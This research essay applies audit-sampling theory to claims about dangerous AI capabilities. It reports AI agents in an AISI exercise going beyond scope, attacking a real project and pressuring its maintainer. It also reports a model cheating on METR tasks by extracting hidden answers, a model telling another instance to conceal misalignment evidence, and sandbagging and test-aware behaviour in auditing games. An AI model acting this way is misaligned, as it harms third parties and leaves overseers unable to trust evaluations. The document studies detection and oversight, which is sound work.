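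R(t) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so software that has worked for 1,000 hours has even odds of working for another 1,000. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure. To be 95% sure of one more period without a failure, the observer would need to see 19 failure-free periods of the same length. This is fewer than the 59 lifetimes above because the earlier calculation set separate limits on the auditor's risk of being wrong and on the chance of failure.

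An observer who already has reasons to trust the software can need less testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's general formula, two numbers, a and b, describe the prior belief:

R(t) = ((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))^a

If a is 1, b acts as the number of failure-free hours the observer credits to the software before testing. To get even odds that the software survives another million hours after a clean 1,000-hour test, the observer has to start with a credit of 999,000 hours. The test contributes only a thousandth of the confidence, and the rest comes from the prior belief. Likewise, an auditor who wants to rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 10,000 tests would need a prior belief worth nearly 2.99 million clean requests.

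A developer's good record is weak evidence for such a belief. By another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas, an observer with no prior knowledge who sees n successes in n trials should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After four releases that stayed below the threshold, the probability that the next one will too is 5/6, or about 83%. Even this assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

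The best reason for a strong prior belief is probably that a model cannot perform a step an attack requires. If a small model fails at routine laboratory troubleshooting, the auditor can reasonably treat it as if it had already given millions of harmless answers, because it has little dangerous help to give. But this reason weakens as models approach the threshold, where the auditor needs it most.

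An expert's doubt about a failure rate also limits the claim that their judgement can support. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that uncertainty about safety claims is inevitable and that expert judgement will probably always play a part. If an expert is 99% sure that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, but has no idea what it is otherwise, the worst case is a 1% chance that the model fails on every request. The chance that the next request produces a failure could then be about 1%, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. To support an overall claim of one in a million in this worst case, the expert's chance of being wrong would have to be below one in a million.

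The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends testing software statistically but recognises that this can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidance for nuclear plants did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed higher reliability had to add separate protections. That limit corresponds to about 30,000 tests without a failure. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise credit each safeguard with no more reliability than its tests support.

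Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their work 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so doubts had shifted from the length of the tests to the equipment that runs them and the method for judging whether each answer is correct.

### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

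Researchers have since developed methods that estimate a rare failure's probability without observing it at its natural rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several on small language models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next, given random inputs in one of eight formats, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. The tokens' true probabilities, measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

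One group of methods, importance sampling, makes the rare event common in testing and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a feature that appears in one in 10,000 inputs tends to trigger the failure. Testers can put the feature into half of their inputs and count each failure among these as 1/5,000 of a failure. The other group records the model's internal states on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them and extrapolates to the rare event. One of these methods splits each state into two parts and recombines the parts of different states. This turns 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

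Both groups of methods did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Before scoring the estimates, however, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, because many estimates were zero and their scoring rule could not handle zeros. An auditor would not know the true probabilities, so they could not make this adjustment.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and formats with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Their own method splits a rare event into stages that are each common enough to estimate. A probability of one in a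 billion, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. Its estimates centred closest to the truth, but they varied more from one token to another, and some were far too low.

When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, their own method usually performed best. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method performed best because it tended to overestimate. An underestimate can lead an auditor to sign a false claim, while an overestimate leads to extra work or an unfair refusal. Auditors of a catastrophic hazard would therefore have reason to prefer the method that overestimates. An estimate of zero would be the most dangerous result, because an auditor could take it as evidence of safety when it may mean only that the search failed.

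None of these methods is ready for use in an audit. Parulekar and Liu tested models with at most four layers and do not know whether their results hold at modern scale. The inputs were random tokens rather than real conversations, and the event was a single token, whereas dangerous help with a weapon may take many pages. Their method may also count internal states that no real text could produce. The true probabilities are also uncertain at the lowest end, because a one-in-a-billion event would occur on average only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety.

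Other work is closer to the failures an auditor would care about. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied the chance that a given query produces a harmful behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the highest chance among the queries tested rises predictably with the number of queries, so the results of a small test can be used to forecast those of a larger one. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. With a test of 10,000 queries, an auditor could forecast results for about 10 million, but not for a billion.

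Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed question. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then corrects the estimate for this change. This takes far fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but an auditor still has to know which question to ask.

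These methods weaken the objection from rarity by reducing the number of tests needed when someone can describe the failure in advance and specify the type of input on which it would occur.

### Attackers who choose their inputs

The sampling formulas work even if the errors aren't random, as long as the auditor draws items at random. If 5% of invoices are false and the auditor picks 59 at random, the chance of finding at least one false invoice is about 95%, even if a fraudster hid the false ones where they thought an auditor was least likely to look. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle when they check a random selection of containers. The principle works because the fraudster has to act before the auditor draws the sample, and the ledger can't change afterward.

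Attackers can search a released model for failures after the audit is over. Suppose only one in a million randomly worded requests for weapons help gets past the safeguards, and the auditor has confirmed this with three million tests. An attacker who finds one of those wordings can use it every time, and if they publish it, so can everyone else. The failure rate for attackers may then be close to 100%. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to study rare outputs, since inputs that are rare in training can become much more likely when someone looks for them.

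This objection is stronger than the objection that failures are rare, because a larger random sample does not answer it. A failure rate of one in a million helps the auditor estimate accidental failures, such as a user receiving dangerous advice without asking for it. For deliberate misuse, the auditor needs to know how hard it is to find an input that causes the failure.

The auditor could sample attackers instead of requests. If 59 people with the skills and time of a likely attacker each try to break the safeguards and all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such people would succeed. But if 1,000 similar people later tried, up to 50 could still succeed, and one success might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Recruits also differ from real attackers, who may work for longer, share methods or use tools developed after the test. Such a trial can therefore support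 a claim about a described type of attacker over a stated period, but not about the most capable attacker who will ever try.

### Uses that nobody can list

To draw a random sample, an auditor needs a list of items, such as a ledger, or a way to generate them. No such list exists for a model's future uses, which include requests from customers the developer does not have yet, through products that nobody has built. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability depends on where people use it. Test inputs have to be statistically representative of actual use, and when they wrote, there was no way to convert a failure rate from one setting into a rate for another.

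An auditor can avoid part of the problem by defining a narrower population. For example, a developer's logs for a given month form a finite list of real user requests. A random sample of these requests can support a conclusion about how the safeguards performed that month. But the conclusion would not cover the next month if the developer launched a new kind of agent in the meantime.

Narrowing the population can also make rare failures much easier to find. Suppose that one in 100,000 requests concerns dangerous biology, and the safeguards fail on 1% of these. Only one in 10 million requests then leads to a failure, and an auditor sampling from all the logs would need about 30 million requests to have a 95% chance of finding one. An auditor who could sample only the requests about dangerous biology would need 299. This hypothetical example shows why auditors should not spread their tests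 evenly across a model's uses.

Those requests are difficult to separate from the rest. If the developer uses its classifier to find them, the auditor will miss the requests that the classifier missed. The auditor could add a random sample of the unflagged requests, but would again need a very large one. Sampling therefore remains possible despite the objection, but its results apply only to uses that the auditor can identify.

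### Events that a test cannot include

Nobody can release a pathogen to see whether a model helped to make it, so claims about how likely a catastrophe is cannot be tested directly. Threshold claims, which concern what a model can do, can still be tested. For instance, the novice trial by Hong and colleagues measured relevant skills without creating a dangerous organism.

A substitute is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real thing, and some parts of an attack have no harmless version to test. A substitute that is too realistic may also put outsiders at risk. This happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given AI agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the agents' full abilities. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network.

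AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some AI agents acted against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but noted that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on human vigilance.

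### What auditors can sample

The AISI incident also shows that auditors can sample for precursors, meaning less serious behaviour that might come before a catastrophe. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, or 8.2%. The exact 95% interval for this rate runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. The rate differed greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
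|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 6.6% |

The last row applies the zero-failure formula to the five models together, with a 5% risk. None of them did anything unsanctioned, but 44 runs are too few to rule out a rate of about one in 16. For Mythos 5, if the true rate is 20.9%, 13 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

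The intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 unsanctioned actions it catalogued came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Without the GitHub messages, fewer of the other runs might have gone wrong.

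The conditions were also unusual, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. An auditor could therefore use the 8.2% as evidence about these models in this test, but not as a failure rate for released products. More runs would also fail to reveal a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

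Records of past activity are easier to sample because they form a fixed list. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who read the logs of four agents chosen at random would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one that took part. A small sample works well when misbehaviour is widespread, but this one would probably have missed a single agent acting alone.

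If even one error is unacceptable, sampling records saves almost no work. To be 95% sure of finding the only bad record among 100, an auditor has to examine 95 of them. If five of the 100 were bad, examining 45 would be enough to be 95% sure of finding at least one. An auditor should therefore examine every approval to switch off a classifier, as with release decisions.

Auditors can also sample the operation of controls. For example, to check whether a classifier misses more than one in 10,000 dangerous requests of a known type, an auditor could send it 30,000 different ones. The auditor would be looking for missed requests rather than attacks, and sending the requests is harmless if no model answers them. Similarly, if monitoring produced an alert for each of 59 staged escapes, the auditor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of escapes like those.

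### Whether precursors predict a catastrophe

In principle, an auditor could use the rate of precursors to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because an attack takes several steps and its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, given the ones before. Parulekar and Liu's method uses the same rule. If an agent acts outside its limits in 8% of runs, and 1% of those actions cause serious harm, then serious harm occurs in about 0.08% of runs.

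The later steps are hard to estimate. AISI identified no harm from any of the 19 actions it catalogued. If the actions were independent, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of about 15% on the chance that such an action causes harm. The actions were related, so the true limit is higher. An auditor therefore has a range from zero to more than 15% for one step, and no data on the step from ordinary harm to mass casualties.

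Littlewood and Strigini argue that minor failures may not predict major ones in software. A mechanical part often weakens gradually under increasing stress, and engineers can measure the weakening before the part breaks, but software failures come from specific and unexpected combinations of events. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Faults that appear often in tests are the easiest to find and fix, so the ones that remain may be of a different kind.

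The best evidence that small tests can predict rare failures comes from Jones and colleagues, who show that the worst responses in a small test can predict the worst responses in one 1,000 times larger. Rare failures may therefore be more predictable in language models than in conventional software. But these forecasts concern more instances of the same behaviour, while an auditor would need to predict a different and much worse one, and nobody can check that prediction without observing catastrophes.

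Past incidents cannot settle the question either. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI missed signs of earlier escapes before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If that is true, the earlier escapes were a warning. To judge how reliable such warnings are, an auditor would also need to count the escapes that led to nothing, and developers may not have detected them all.

Precursors are more useful for rejecting a claim than for confirming one. If a developer claims that its agents stay within their permitted limits, nine failures in 43 runs are enough to reject the claim for those conditions, even if such failures never lead to a catastrophe. If the developer reported 43 clean runs, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above about 7% per run, and could say nothing about the chance of a catastrophe.

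## Detection risk that larger samples do not reduce

The sampling formulas work only if a test that reaches a failure also reveals it. An auditor may choose the wrong test, misread the result or test a subject that presents itself falsely. These are all non-sampling risks, which a larger sample does not reduce.

### A floor under detection risk

Suppose there is a probability q that the auditor's method cannot reveal a flaw at all. If the method can reveal it, each test does so with probability p. After n tests, the detection risk is

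DR = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

Running more tests shrinks the second term but leaves q unchanged. The figures below are illustrative, with p at 5%.

| Tests | Detection risk if the method always works | Detection risk if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.8% | 23.9% |
| 118 | 0.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 20.0% |

The auditor in the earlier worked example could accept a detection risk of 12.5%. If q is 20%, no sample is large enough to reach that level. If q is 10%, the auditor needs 70 tests, compared with 41 if the method always worked.

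According to the PCAOB's current sampling standard, good planning and supervision can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level, although an amended paragraph on this risk takes effect on December 15, 2026. The claim is plausible for invoices, because auditors have checked them for generations and their errors are familiar. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have no comparable experience, so an auditor has little basis for setting q near zero.

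### Weak tests and tests that a model recognises

Enlarging the sample does not correct a flaw in the test. If a model fails laboratory questions because the evaluators' software cuts off its answers, it will still fail them when the evaluators ask 300 instead of 30.

Detection risk can also come from the tester. Some evaluators use AI models to question other models. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents for deliberate misuse, argues that these automated auditors perform badly when they have to play a malicious user who wants to cause a catastrophe. They either refuse the role or fail to get the target to produce anything harmful, so estimates of catastrophic risk come out too low. The paper offers its own tool as a remedy, so its criticism of existing tools needs independent confirmation. But if a tester refused the role every time, an auditor who counted every test without harmful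 output as a pass would record only passes, however many tests were run.

A second problem is test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that is aware of a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may sandbag, which means hiding what it can do. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, cite earlier studies in which leading models behaved differently during evaluations and could imitate less capable systems. They add that developers could cause sandbagging by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

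Suppose an auditor runs 299 tests without a failure, which would normally rule out a failure rate above 1%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well whenever it does, only about 30 tests provide evidence about real use. Thirty clean tests rule out only rates above about 10%, and the auditor doesn't know which 30 they are. If the model recognises every test, the sample provides no evidence about real use, whatever its size. The auditor could compare the test results with records of real use, although a difference might have other causes, such as easier requests.

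### Three measurements of one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how it scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

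METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. The table's last column applies each result to an illustrative claim that Sol's horizon is below 100 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Claim of a horizon below 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Supported |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unsettled |
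| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Contradicted |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The last number is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Under standard scoring, the interval spans a factor of eight, but changing the scoring rule moves the estimate by a factor of more than 20. More runs of the same tasks could narrow the intervals but would not help an auditor choose a scoring rule. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, because any cheating it missed counts as an honest success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

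If a company has lost the documents for an invoice in a financial auditor's sample and no other procedure is suitable, the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) requires the auditor to treat the invoice as misstated. The PCAOB lets auditors do no further work on an untestable item if counting it as misstated would not change their conclusion. Otherwise, they should consider alternative procedures.

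For a claim that a model stays below a threshold, the equivalent is to count cheating as success, because the evaluators don't know whether the model would have failed without cheating. If the model still scores below the threshold, the auditor can accept the claim despite the cheating. METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure is reasonable for tracking how well models do legitimate work, but in an audit of a threshold claim it would resolve the doubt in the developer's favour.

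The illustrative claim does not hold, so an auditor would need other evidence, as METR did. METR used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This evidence was a sensible substitute but a weaker one, because OpenAI supplied part of it and the long-term trend cannot show whether a particular model departs from it.

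### Selected results

A developer can mislead an auditor with accurate results. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, but the test is noisy enough that the model has a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold on any one run. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a false pass rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). With this selective reporting, extra testing makes a wrong audit opinion more likely. The staff may sincerely believe the score they report, because people look harder for faults in results they dislike.

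An auditor cannot find missing results by checking the reported ones. Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded sales, and the PCAOB suggests that they sample shipping documents instead of the sales ledger. An auditor of an AI developer could use the logs of its computing clusters to list every evaluation that ran, then ask for the result of each.

Developers may also control what outside evaluators publish. METR worked on Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says that both sides informally understood the review to concern confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Even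 if OpenAI never used this right, a reader who sees only favourable evaluations cannot tell whether a developer blocked an unfavourable one.

### What auditors assume about fraud

Auditors distinguish fraud from error by whether the act was intentional. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, states that the risk of missing a material misstatement is higher for fraud than for error. People who commit fraud try to hide it, and collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. Procedures that are effective at finding errors may therefore miss fraud.

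The risk is higher still when managers commit the fraud, because they can manipulate records and override the controls that restrain other employees. The IAASB requires auditors to treat management override as a fraud risk at every company, however honest its managers appear. It also requires them to presume a fraud risk in revenue, but they may set that presumption aside if they document their reasons, which they cannot do for override.

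Fraud requires an incentive or pressure, a perceived opportunity and a way for people to justify it to themselves. An AI developer's managers could have all three. A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities lets them release a model sooner, they choose the tests, and they can tell themselves that the test exaggerates the danger. This is not evidence that any developer has committed fraud, but an auditor would have good reason to presume a risk of management override, as in a financial audit.

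| Procedure in ISA 240 | Possible counterpart for a threshold claim |
|---|---|
| Test accounting entries made at the end of the period | Examine changes to scores or grading rules shortly before release |
| Compare past estimates with what happened | Compare earlier capability estimates with what users later achieved |
| Ask for the business reason behind unusual transactions | Ask why staff dropped a test or changed the model version |
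| Vary procedures unpredictably | Use tasks and dates that the developer does not know |

Auditors are also not allowed to design tests that favour evidence supporting management. An auditor who only reran the developer's own evaluations would probably break this rule, because those evaluations produced the claim being audited.

### A dishonest manager, a faulty instrument or neither

A model that distorts its own test resembles a dishonest manager in some ways. Its behaviour depends on whether someone is checking, so an auditor benefits from being unpredictable. Models may also do something like collude. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI shared with it included cases where a model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. An auditor who catches a model doing this should put less trust in everything else it produces, including its written reasoning, as the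 IAASB tells auditors who find fraud to reconsider managers' statements.

The resemblance to fraud is limited, however. The IAASB defines fraud as an intentional act by managers, employees or other people who use deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage, and it hopes that the likelihood of detection and punishment will deter such people. A model has no career to protect, and nobody can prosecute it. Financial auditors also rely partly on signed statements from managers, but an auditor cannot rely on a signed statement from a model.

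Much under-elicitation resembles the error of a faulty instrument, which involves no motive and which an engineer can correct by measuring something whose true value is known. Software that cuts off a model's answers causes this kind of error. If a thermometer reads two degrees too low whether or not anyone is checking it, an engineer can add two degrees to every reading. Auditors can also do things to a model that they cannot do to a manager, such as copying it, examining its internal activity and training the copy. But a correction measured in tests that a model recognises may be wrong in real use, because the model may behave differently there.

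A closer comparison is a car whose software reduces emissions only when it detects a laboratory test. The car has no intent, yet it defeats the test more thoroughly than a faulty gauge would. If the manufacturer wrote the software on purpose, it committed the fraud, and the car is more like a forged document. The same would be true of a developer that trained a model to do badly on dangerous-capability tests. But a model could also acquire this behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

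An auditor can act without deciding whether a model has intentions. Under the IAASB's standard, financial auditors likewise do not determine whether fraud has legally occurred, and the standard acknowledges that they often cannot tell a fraudulent estimate from a mistaken one. An AI auditor needs to know whether the error depends on the test. Better tests and calibration can reduce an error that does not, but one that does requires fraud procedures and evidence that the model cannot influence.

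A clean record is ambiguous when a model may be able to avoid detection. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour. If future models showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more concerned, since they could have learned to hide it. METR adds that traditional pre-release tests cannot settle whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

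### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can measure detection risk directly with auditing games, in which they plant a known flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it. The share of planted flaws that the auditors miss estimates their detection risk, and the share of sound models that they flag as flawed is their false-alarm rate.

In a 2025 study led by Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams that did not know the objective found it. The resulting miss rate of one in four is a very rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 81%. The teams examined only this model, so their results provide no false-alarm rate.

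In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to AI agents that could chat with it, analyse data and use tools for examining its internal workings. Under realistic conditions, an agent found the objective 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. Running many of them in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%, about the chance of at least one success in four independent attempts at 13% each (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%). The agents probably shared blind spots, or lost some correct findings in combining them.

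Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, included sound models in their game. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could. The other three were sound, but the red team gave two of them odd habits intended to look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to decide which models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal activity. In a second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models.

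| Phase | Sandbagging models caught | Sound models accused | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training access | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training access | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Taylor and colleagues describe both results as worse than chance. After the first phase, the blue team was confident that only one of the five models should go into use, and that model was a sandbagger. With training access, the team caught it and cleared one sound model, but lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger. The team ran out of time before it could apply its best method to every model. Later analysis suggests the method would probably have corrected two of the three remaining mistakes.

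In a financial audit, extra work usually corrects a false alarm, but in this game 80 extra hours of work cleared only one sound model in three. An audit that flags nearly every model doesn't help a regulator decide which one to stop.

The best method was to train a model on a single correct demonstration of the test task. In later analysis, this restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it was less effective at identifying them because it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. This may not matter much for a threshold claim, which concerns what the model can do and not why it did badly before. An auditor could train a copy of the model and use the higher score without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. But this requires permission to train the developer's model, and a correct demonstration of a weapons task would itself be dangerous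 material.

### A larger benchmark

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The models do not disclose the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each run it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

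The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue. Detection risk was therefore 64.5% with chat and 42% with the best tool, far above the 12.5% in the earlier worked example. The scoring was also lenient, because a list with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counted as a success. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model. A stronger agent might do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues do not yet know by how much.

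Detection rates varied widely around the averages. The chat-only agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, it found the scepticism in only 1 of 16. At that rate, an auditor would need 47 independent runs for a 95% chance of finding the behaviour at least once. Two other tools each found it in 15 of 16 runs, so switching to either would reduce detection risk with far fewer runs than repeating the chat-only test.

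More evidence sometimes made the agent less successful. When it could read summaries of another automated auditor's conversations, it succeeded in 30.9% of runs, below the 35.5% for chat alone. It relied too much on the summaries and asked the target about a third as many questions. Another tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false confessions.

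The agent also misread good evidence. One planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery. In auditing standards' terms, it examined the right document but failed to recognise the misstatement.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

To use these detection rates in practice, an auditor would need to know whether real flaws are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small part of the model, while a flaw that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues think that their models may be harder to catch than accidental sandbaggers, which might reveal their plans in written reasoning. They add that a real sandbagger might adapt to the auditor's methods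 and be harder to catch. Neither team measured the difference, so an auditor has no measured basis for adjusting the rates up or down.

The results also depend on which flaws the researchers chose. If AuditBench had contained more easily detected behaviours, such as concern for animal welfare, the average success rate would have been higher even if the auditors were no better. None of its 14 behaviours is a concealed ability to help with weapons. The sandbagging game did test concealed abilities, but on tasks with clear right answers, whereas a threshold claim may rest on open-ended laboratory work. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from the game's ten models and one blue team.

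The auditors also knew they were looking for something. AuditBench's agent had instructions to identify a planted behaviour, and the blue team knew that some of its models might be sandbagging. An auditor in an ordinary engagement may see nothing wrong and stop sooner, so the measured success rates may be too high for ordinary audits, even for flaws of the same kind.

Planted flaws are still a good way to show that a method does not work. If a team misses most of the flaws planted in a developer's model, nobody should rely on its clean opinion about similar flaws. Showing that a team is good enough takes much more work. For 95% confidence that it misses no more than one planted flaw in eight, the team would have to find 23 independent flaws out of 23. Taylor and colleagues' final game took 48 person-hours of auditing per model, so 23 models would take about 1,100 person-hours, not counting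 preparation or the sound models needed to measure false alarms. A developer or regulator could spread the planted models over several years of ordinary audits without telling the team which engagements contained one.

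## Whether inherent, control and detection risk can be multiplied

Auditors who put figures on inherent, control and detection risk multiply them to get audit risk. In the earlier worked example, 80% × 50% × 12.5% came to 5%. Accounting researchers have disagreed since the early 1980s about what such a figure means to the reader of an opinion, and whether multiplying is right when the three risks affect one another.

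### What the product measures

The 5% is the joint probability that a claim is still misstated after the developer's controls and that the auditor misses the misstatement. Someone reading a clean opinion needs the conditional probability that the claim is false given that the auditor has signed. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, considered the conditional probability the more appropriate measure and noted that the two do not always rise and fall together.

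Of 1,000 threshold claims with the same risks, 400 are false after the developers' controls. The auditors find 350 of these and miss 50. The reader's risk depends on what happens to the 350 false claims the auditors find.

| What happens to the 350 false claims | Clean opinions | False claims among them | Reader's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditors refuse a clean opinion | 650 | 50 | 7.7% |
| The developers correct the claims and the auditors sign | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

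When auditors refuse, the reader's risk is

(p × DR) ÷ (p × DR + 1 − p)

where p is IR × CR, the chance that a claim is false when it reaches the auditor. If few claims are false, this is close to the joint risk, but the two separate quickly as p rises. Detection risk is 12.5% in every row below.

| Claims that are false before the auditor's tests | Joint risk | Reader's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
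| 40% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 10% | 33% |
| 95% | 11.9% | 70% |

Leslie made a similar comparison in 1984. In one of his examples, with inherent risk at 75%, the American formula gave a risk of 2.25% and the conditional formula 8.26%. With inherent risk at 99%, the figures were 2.97% and 74.81%. He argued that only the conditional formula was appropriate for judging the evidence at the end of an audit, because an auditor who is almost certain that accounts are wrong should not be reassured by a test that finds nothing. A Canadian study group had already adopted the conditional formula. Woodhead wrote in *Audit Risk Modelling* (1992) that the product had remained the main approach in the United States and Britain until recently.

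The choice changes how much work an auditor plans. To hold the reader's risk at 5% when 40% of claims are false, the auditor has to cut detection risk from 12.5% to 7.9%. When 80% are false, detection risk has to fall from 6.25% to 1.3%. Threshold claims about models close to a threshold may well be false at a rate closer to 80%.

Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, accepted most of Leslie's argument but added false alarms. An auditor who wrongly rejects sound accounts signs fewer true ones, so false ones make up a larger share of those signed. If the auditors of the 1,000 claims become more suspicious, they might miss only 40 false claims instead of 50 but also reject two-thirds of the 600 true ones, the rate at which the blue team accused sound models in the second phase of the sandbagging game. The joint risk then falls to 4%, but the reader's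 risk rises to 16.7%, because 40 of the 240 clean opinions are wrong. This is why Johnstone insisted that nobody can interpret an auditor's acceptance without knowing both error rates.

### Reviews that allow fixes before publication

Some reviewers of AI developers may comment on a draft so that the developer can correct it before publication. If the developer corrects every error and the reviewer then signs, the reader's risk equals the joint risk of 5%. Kinney reached the same condition in a later paper (1989). Prinsloo summarises it in *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches* (2008): the formula gives the risk actually achieved only if every initial rejection ends in error-free accounts and a clean opinion.

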